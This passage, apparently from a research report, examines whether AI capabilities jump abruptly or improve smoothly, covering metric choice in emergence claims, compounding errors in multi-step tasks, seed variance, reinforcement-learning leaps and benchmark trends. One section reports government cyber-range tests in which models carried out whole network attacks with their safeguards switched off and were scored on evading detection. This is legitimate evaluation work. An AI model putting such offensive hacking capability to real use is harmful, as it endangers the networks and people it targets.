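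The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of emergence. One family of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, with errors that fell smoothly as the networks grew. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only images rebuilt to within a fixed error limit. Another family classified handwritten characters, and its accuracy also appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but they don't establish how often this happened in language models.

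The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because a curve can be smooth without anyone knowing in advance where it will rise.

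### A twenty-step task, scored two ways

The same effect appears in a composite system. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and succeeds only if every step does. The task's success rate is then the per-step success rate raised to the 20th power.

| Per-step success | Steps right out of 20 | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |
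| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Both scores describe the same runs, and neither jumps. The share of steps done right rises by 19 percentage points, while whole-task success rises by 81.

Percentage points understate gains near 100%, so it would be a mistake to treat the gentler score as the true one. In log-odds, the per-step rate gains 3.2 units and whole-task success gains 6.0. Whole-task success still rises faster, but by a factor of about 1.9, compared with more than 4 in percentage points.

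### No successes in fifty attempts

Small samples can make the bottom of the curve look flat. If a system succeeds 1% of the time, 50 trials will show no successes about 60% of the time. An evaluator who sees 0 out of 50 can rule out only success rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

A system that gets about 87% of steps right will complete the 20-step task 6% of the time. A score of zero could therefore come from a system that can do almost nothing or from one that gets most steps right. If the second system's per-step error rate falls from 13% to 5%, it will complete 36% of tasks. Anyone who took the zero to mean the system had no ability will think that a new ability has appeared.

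More trials make it easier to detect a low success rate, but the number needed grows quickly as the rate falls. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 300 trials if the success rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling answers until a fixed number are correct, in practice one or two, and estimating the success rate from the number of attempts. This can measure very low rates, at least on problems that random guessing would never solve.

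Running an agent repeatedly until it achieves a rare success is usually too expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, so a one-in-a-thousand success would cost about $72,000 on average for a single task. Scoring individual steps is much cheaper. Fifty runs of a 20-step task yield up to 1,000 step results, enough to estimate an 80% per-step success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points if the steps are independent.

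### When a partly right answer is worthless

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that an exact answer is often the only useful one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help measure whether a model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smoother metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

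Wei also pointed to BIG-Bench tasks on which performance rose sharply at the same model size under several partial-credit metrics. The disagreement is partly over which metrics are gradual enough. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that ROUGE-L-Sum, a common metric, changes sharply when errors are rare, even though it gives credit for partly matching text.

Scores for agents can also be called arbitrary. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a partial-credit score that adds up the weights of the subtasks an agent completes. An agent that completes 8 of 10 subtasks scores 80% if all the subtasks have equal weight, but 50% if the two it missed carry half the total weight. Choosing the weights requires judging what each subtask is worth without the others.

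Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gave a different reply in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For example, if the heights of individual jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, raising the average from 90 to 110 centimetres raises the chance of clearing the hurdle from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the average would have to rise by 40 centimetres to produce the same change.

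It is easy to measure how high an athlete jumps, but Barak argues that for many real tasks, we don't know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. For example, an evaluator can list the lemmas in a proof only after someone has found the proof, and a different proof may need different lemmas. A developer might therefore predict a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

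The answer depends partly on where the all-or-nothing rule comes from. In the experiment with handwritten characters, the researchers imposed it by grouping separate images and counting a group as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly, though nothing outside the experiment required this. In a composite system, the rule often comes from the task. If step 7 uses the result of step 6, a mistake at step 6 ruins both, and a proof that relies on a false lemma fails. Changing the metric can reveal progress on such a task, but it doesn't change whether the system completes it.

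### A threshold in training loss

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because they have no chain of steps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied these questions by comparing models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss is the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text.

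Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks. On eight, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam, a set of school mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of them.

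Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If performance is measured above chance, their formula is

performance = 0 when loss is above η, and f(loss) when loss is below η

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. The definition explains why a small model can gain an "emergent" ability when it trains on more text: the extra training takes its loss past the threshold.

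The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gave the correct option and the Brier score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. Lower Brier scores are better. With four equally common answers, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing any more about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

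They make the same objection to the LaMDA results. They calculate that only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues show Brier scores. This result depends on their assumption that the published scores were divided by the number of options.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) shows how a continuous metric can mislead. On six tasks where accuracy rose suddenly, the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect options began to widen only when accuracy began its sudden rise. If a model gives all the options a higher probability as it improves at predicting text, a metric based only on the correct option's probability will improve before the model can distinguish that option from the incorrect ones.

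Small samples don't explain the flat stretch on MMLU either. With 14,042 questions, luck would typically move a score near 25% by only about 0.4 percentage points. But the evidence for a common threshold is narrower than the number of benchmarks suggests, because two of the four are similar exams and the other two contain the same problems in different languages. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

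Du and colleagues found that performance bends at the threshold. It is flat before that point and rises gradually after it, much like the success rate of an orchestrator that has just become good enough to use a tool. Extending the flat part of the line wouldn't have predicted the rise, but the score doesn't skip any values.

So the critique shows that a jump in an all-or-nothing score doesn't imply a discontinuity in the system. It also removes much of the evidence that larger models differ in kind, since they would get the same scores if they merely made fewer errors. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that emergence concerns how a network's parts work together, and that disputes over metrics miss this. If so, a benchmark score alone can't settle the question under any metric.

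The critique does not rule out steep changes in useful outcomes. A system that goes from completing 1% of its jobs to completing 67% has changed greatly for its users, even though its per-step success rate rose only from 80% to 98%. The critique also does not show that every component improves smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics.

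*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests several checks before anyone claims emergence, including using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and varying the prompts. A jump that remains after these checks is more likely to reflect a change in the model.

### Which score suits a composite system?

OSWorld 2.0 scores the same runs both ways. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent earns partial credit for each one its final result satisfies. The table shows June 2026 results for agents that took one action at a time.

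| Model | Partial credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 18.5% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, partial credit rises 2.3-fold and completion rises 6.6-fold. Completion rises far less steeply than it would if checkpoints were independent. In that case, an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 49% of the time would almost never complete a task. Checkpoint successes cluster, as successes did in the programming tasks of Zeng and colleagues.

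Partial credit doesn't always rise before the number of completed tasks does. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, partial credit barely changed, while the number of completed tasks rose from 15 to 20 out of 108. Five tasks could easily be luck. But a system can also improve mainly by finishing work it used to leave almost done, which may barely change the average over all the checkpoints.

Work can also earn a high partial score and still be useless. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, had agents research topics on the web and turn the results into documents, spreadsheets and slides. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet, got 64.7% of the evaluation steps right but fully completed only 3 of the 110 tasks (2.7%). One of its slide decks passed 59% of the steps, but Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable because the layout was so messy.

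Partial credit is the better score for studying the mechanism because it can show improvement while whole-task success is still near zero. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail result gives little information about how far an agent got or where it began to go wrong. But the partial scores need to come from complete runs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites an agent on a software project that scored 93.2% when it did each stage separately but 21.1% when it worked through them continuously.

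An end-to-end score is the better measure of the consequence if the grading is reliable. Grading errors compound across steps, just as an agent's errors do. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a perfect 25-step piece of work will fail about 40% of the time. Gill and colleagues' automatic graders agreed with a human expert on 82 of 100 sampled step results. Some of the agents' failures could therefore be grading errors, although the researchers' own reference solutions passed every step.

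The value of a partly correct result depends on how much work it takes to repair. At 95% per-step success, a 20-step task contains one mistake on average. If the system flags the doubtful step, a person can fix it and still save most of the work, so the partial score is close to the result's real value. If the person has to check all 20 steps to find the mistake, and checking takes as long as doing the work, even the 36% of runs with no mistakes save no time.

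## Do the components themselves always improve smoothly?

Multiplication, voting and delegation can all produce jumps from components that improve gradually. If a component acquires a skill abruptly, the combined system's capability can jump without any of these mechanisms. There is good evidence that small models sometimes acquire skills abruptly, and weaker evidence that large models do.

### Identical recipes, different results

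The result of training a neural network depends partly on chance. Developers start with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually shuffle the training data. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Most studies of scaling train only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed between them. They trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained another 250 per size to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60.

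At many sizes, the addition scores fell into two clusters. Some models could handle the longer sums, others almost never could, and few were in between. These clusters came from models with the same design and training, whereas the two-humped scores from the building simulations pooled different models and requests.

As the models grew, the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value. The average score rose more gradually, and the share of models that scored above 20% generally did too. When the researchers plotted one model per size, as an ordinary scaling study would, some plots showed a sudden step and others a nearly straight line.

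For example, suppose that models of five increasing sizes learn a skill in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed. This would look like a fixed size threshold, but a second set of runs could easily put the threshold at a different size.

Zhao and colleagues also tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mix of news articles and MMLU exam questions, with 80 different resets for each mix. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. Models with 1.5 billion parameters reached that score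 with only 10% exam questions.

Since 25% is chance, the clusters mostly separate models that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format from models that hadn't. This difference isn't a jump in knowledge, but it matters in a composite system, where a component that returns answers in the wrong format may be useless. The 80 models also shared most of their pretrained weights, so they varied less than 80 models trained from scratch might.

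### Why both camps are partly wrong

If the metric had created these clusters, a continuous metric should have merged them. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by their loss on the worst token in each answer, and the Qwen models by their loss on the exam. Both sets of scores still formed clusters. For the mix with 10% exam questions, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scores had a single peak (p < 0.001), but loss on the training text did form one smooth peak. A jump between two runs can therefore be real even when it does not show up in overall training loss.

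The results also count against the idea that an ability just appears at a certain size. In the addition task, some runs first succeeded at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Smaller models may occasionally learn a skill that seems to require a large one.

There was still a sharp threshold at the small end of the size range. No run succeeded below the minimum size, and a separate cluster of successful runs appeared just above it. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so nobody can test whether the change would be gradual over smaller steps.

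Larger models can also have more extreme results. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" and the rule "move the main auxiliary verb". Only the second rule is correct in English. With three layers, the models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

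### Learning where to look

Language models are usually transformers, networks in which attention heads control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links sudden gains to changes in these heads. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and covered ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

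The tests were simple. In one, a model saw a string of characters followed by the same string without its last character, and had to supply that character. Baherwani and colleagues counted the skill as learned when the correct token became the model's most likely answer. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds.

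The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring saved copies of the model. For most of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart, which is 0.7% of the full run but about 2 billion tokens of text. That is too far apart to tell whether the rise was discontinuous.

To find the cause, the researchers took attention patterns from the copy of the model saved just after the rise and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, changing nothing else. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. In the repetition task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another found the token to copy, and the model needed both. So a single model, like a composite system, can depend on several parts working together.

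This is stronger evidence than a correlation in time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that changes inside a model and changes in its behaviour need not coincide. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads because those heads raised the correct answer's probability on that same prompt, which makes a large combined effect more likely.

The main results also use only one prompt per skill. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several repetition prompts, only seven of the ten largest models solved them all. A single model could learn to solve different prompts at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually.

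The researchers used artificial tasks to study why attention patterns are hard to learn. In one task, each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular bits from a 16-bit input was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the output, so finding part of the pattern brings little benefit. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped each time the model found the right bits for another output. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the model learned almost immediately.

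Longer inputs made the search harder. In a second task, each new cell in a grid depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, but a nudge toward the solution again removed the delay.

An abrupt change of this kind can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. A simple formula based on batch size and context length (the amount of text a model reads at once) accounted for about 97% of the variation in when these heads appeared. Doubling the batch size reduced the training steps needed by about 28%, and doubling the context length by about a third.

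### A phase transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model?

Hong and Hong (2025) make a stronger claim in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. Between passes 230 and 250 through the data, several statistics of its output changed direction together, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

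Each of Hong and Hong's statistics starts by sorting words into correct and incorrect, and one wrong letter makes a word incorrect. This reliance on an all-or-nothing metric weakens their argument that, since their statistics are continuous, the choice of metric can't explain the change. The model also usually wrote its most likely next character, so a small change in probabilities could switch its output from one word to another.

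Hong and Hong's samples suggest a fast but continuous change. After 150 passes the output was mostly fragments, after 250 it mixed fragments with short words, and after 350 real words dominated. In physics, a true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows. Hong and Hong tested only one size of model and left this check to future work. Their evidence supports a rapid reorganisation in a very small model, but it doesn't establish that this was a phase transition in the physicist's sense or that larger models behave the same way.

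### Leaps during reinforcement learning

Developers often train orchestrators and specialist models by reinforcement learning, which can itself produce abrupt jumps in capability because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works. In some games the lock has changed and only another tool will open it. After the key fails twice, switching tools is more likely to work, but the models had seen few examples of switching.

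In 138 of 210 training runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for only some of them in 19. An obstacle counted as learned if the model's chance of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points. That is a low bar, so the counts show more clearly that the nine skills changed together than how much they changed.

The odds of success changed gradually, as in the addition task. The best predictor was the number of groups of attempts expected to include a successful switch. With about 10 such groups, 10% of runs succeeded, compared with 50% at about 35 groups and 90% at about 80. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% therefore took eight times as much useful experience, even though a single run usually learned everything or nothing.

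These models had at most 85 million parameters, but larger pretrained models can also improve abruptly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on programming puzzles in an invented language. Before training, it solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded partly correct programs, then only fully correct ones. For about 450 steps of the second stage, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole set.

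This all-or-nothing score may have hidden earlier progress. Partial credit rose during the first stage but soon levelled off while almost no programs were fully correct, so it was little help in predicting what followed. On a harder family of puzzles, the same approach never produced a fully correct program.

The mix of training tasks can determine whether progress is smooth. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified transformer that progress is steady when each level of difficulty is only modestly harder than the last, because learning one level brings the next within reach. Large gaps between levels lead to long plateaus followed by jumps. The paper's multiplication experiments showed the same pattern. Progress was steady when the numbers gradually increased in length, but widely spaced lengths caused delays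 and jumps.

### How far this carries to frontier models

Results on broad benchmarks are mostly stable across seeds. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined the same 50 Pythia runs and found consistent average accuracy, except in two runs whose loss had spiked during training. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different starting weights. Across 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was typically between 0.2 and 2 percentage points. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models averaged 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks among eight 1.3-billion-parameter models.

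Average scores can be stable even when particular skills improve abruptly. If a benchmark depends equally on 200 skills that a model learns at different times, each leap moves the score by only half a point. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, even though their average scores were close. That disagreement may partly reflect different skills and partly guesswork on hard questions.

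The ten larger models also can't be used to test for clustering on MMLU, because none had moved clearly above chance when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, as did the probability it gave to correct answers. But the 7-billion-parameter models had already improved steadily on a version of the exam that scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, so the later jump may have come largely from learning to use the letters. With only one such run, we can't tell whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point.

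Nobody has published dozens of training runs of a frontier model that differ only in their random seeds, so there is no direct test at that scale. In the Pythia and Qwen experiments, larger models learned the tested skills more reliably, which suggests that the seed matters little for elementary skills in frontier models. It could still matter for skills that those models can only just learn. The small experiments make leaps in such skills plausible, but they can't show how common or large those leaps are.

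### One lucky run

Suppose a task requires one component to perform ten steps correctly, and everything else always works. The component acquires a certain skill in 30% of training runs. It gets each step right 95% of the time with the skill and 5% of the time without it. The system therefore completes about 60% of tasks if the component acquired the skill, and almost none if it didn't.

Averaging over runs hides this. The component succeeds on 32% of steps on average, and a system that needed ten independent steps at that rate would complete about one task in 89,000. The actual systems complete 18% of tasks on average, but each one scores either far above or far below that.

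Suppose the developer improves the training so that 40% of runs acquire the skill, and trains a replacement. There is a 28% chance that the system goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding 60% of the time. There is also an 18% chance that the old component had the skill and the new one lacks it, in which case the system goes from succeeding 60% of the time to almost never succeeding, even though the training method improved.

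Developers can also train several versions and keep the best. If each run has a 10% chance of acquiring the skill, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. This is affordable for a small orchestrator or specialist, but rarely for a frontier model. It works only if each run gets a full training budget. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split one budget into eight fresh starts, the skill appeared in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 9 of 10 when they spent the whole budget on one continuous run.

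## Have working AI systems jumped, and did many abilities jump together?

In late 2026, one OpenAI model succeeded on every completed attempt at a task that another, released that July, had always failed (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The task came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network and has no deliberately planted way in.

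| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions limit how well the results apply to real companies, but they don't obviously explain the difference between the models.

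The change was steep. If Sol made 12 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's could have been as low as 76% (each with 95% confidence). Even between those two limits, the gain is 2.4 units of log-odds. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the two models are only 4 points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, at 162 and 166. The success rate therefore rose by at least 0.6 units of log-odds per index point, about three times the slope of ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles. This comparison is rough because the index covers general ability, and GPT-6 Astra may have improved more at hacking than at other things.

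The results can't show a discontinuity, because nobody tested a model between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

Limits on time and spending could have produced part of the jump. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half. A model that gradually gets faster can therefore seem to gain an ability when its typical solving time drops below the limit. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

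The runs are also repeated attempts at a single task. A model that can break into this network may do so nearly every time, so 12 successes out of 12 show high reliability on one network. Results on 12 different networks of similar difficulty might have been much more mixed.

### Separate skills and whole attacks

Other tests suggest that the skills involved improved less abruptly. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, compared the same two models on short exercises. From Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

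On a task with 32 independent steps, gains of this size would raise the chance of completing the whole task from 0.6% at 85% success per step to 14% at 94% and 72% at 99%. But Irregular's exercises aren't the steps of Zero Energy, so this calculation shows only that modest gains in single skills could have been enough.

The evasion score may also explain why the jump was so large. The network had no security team, so poor evasion did little to lower a model's success rate. Against active defenders, evasion could become the lagging step that keeps both models' success rates low. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although Zero Energy was a hardened network.

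The institute has fuller results for its earlier ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network with a planted entry point. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

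So success on The Last Ones passed through intermediate values. Even the rise from 3 to 6 might be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

The institute also gave models separate expert-level security exercises. gentic news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* lists scores of 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, and reports differ on whether GPT-5.5 did so in two or three of ten attempts. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the exercise score rose by 19 points, or 0.8 units of log-odds, while whole attacks went from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. This is consistent with steady improvement at each step of a long attack. A stronger test would count how many steps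 each model completed on the same range. The headline results for Zero Energy count only complete solutions, so they don't show how close Sol came.

### From under 1% to 79%

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a system has to work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the test's standard setup, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The best score rose by at least 5.9 units of log-odds in eight months, which is more than the 4.4 units needed to go from 10% to 90%.

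With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. In September, OpenAI had reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing that figure directly with the March scores could make the effect of a better setup look like an improvement in the model. Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used the same model, so the 30-point gap between their scores can't come from the weights and shows that the scaffold changed what the system could do.

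Scores on other single tests have risen nearly as fast. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

These tests show that working systems can improve abruptly from one release to the next, but none of them isolates a component. A new release usually combines changes to the training data, the amount of training, and how the model reasons and uses tools. In a system built around one model, it also replaces the planner, the worker and often the checker. To show that the jump came from a small gain in one component, an evaluator would have to upgrade only that component.

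### When coding agents became dependable

Users have reported jumps too. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison dates the first inflection point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released several GPT-5.1 models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had existed for nine months, but Willison had to correct it too often for it to save time until it ran on Opus 4.5 and its results were generally right.

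The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could solve most problems by brute force if it had a clear goal and the right tools. The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and at making fun games. Willison can't decide whether Fable 5.2, released in November, is a fourth or another gradual improvement.

A gradual improvement can abruptly change how people work. Suppose a programming job takes an hour by hand. Describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and fixing a bad result takes another 90. The agent breaks even when it succeeds half the time. At a 45% success rate, the programmer loses an average of 4.5 minutes per job by using it, and at 55% the programmer saves 4.5 minutes. A programmer who notices might go from never using the agent to always using it, although the average time saved per job changed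 by only nine minutes.

METR's time horizons are a check on the first of Willison's dates. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon was 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which came out about eight weeks later. That is growth by a factor of 2.4. When METR ran the same tasks with new testing software, the horizons were 164 and 270 minutes, a factor of 1.6. At the growth rate METR (2026) found for the period since 2024, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in eight weeks. Opus 4.5 may have been somewhat ahead of the trend, but the uncertainty range for its horizon runs from under 2 hours to over 20.

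Another user, Jozefiak (2026), identifies the jumps as Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*. Only Fable 5 is on both users' lists. If every ability had improved at once, the lists should match more closely. People who do different work probably reach their break-even points at different releases.

### METR's trend

A broad measure can show whether many abilities jumped together. METR's time-horizon trend has steepened without an obvious break. In its January 2026 revision, time horizons doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had probably sped up somewhat, but without very large jumps. This was despite much more reinforcement learning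 and several training runs far larger than GPT-4's.

The largest apparent leap soon afterwards is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The recent trend would have predicted 8 to 10 hours, which is within that range.

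Changing the tasks can also change the results, even when the models stay the same. When METR revised its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

The growth rate appears more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human working times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

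A steady increase in capability can produce a sudden increase in time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model that becomes able to do the 2-minute tasks is therefore close to being able to do the 30-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models METR tested passed through this easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour, so some of the growth in time horizon during those years may overstate how much the models improved.

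*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

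### Five points on Epoch's index

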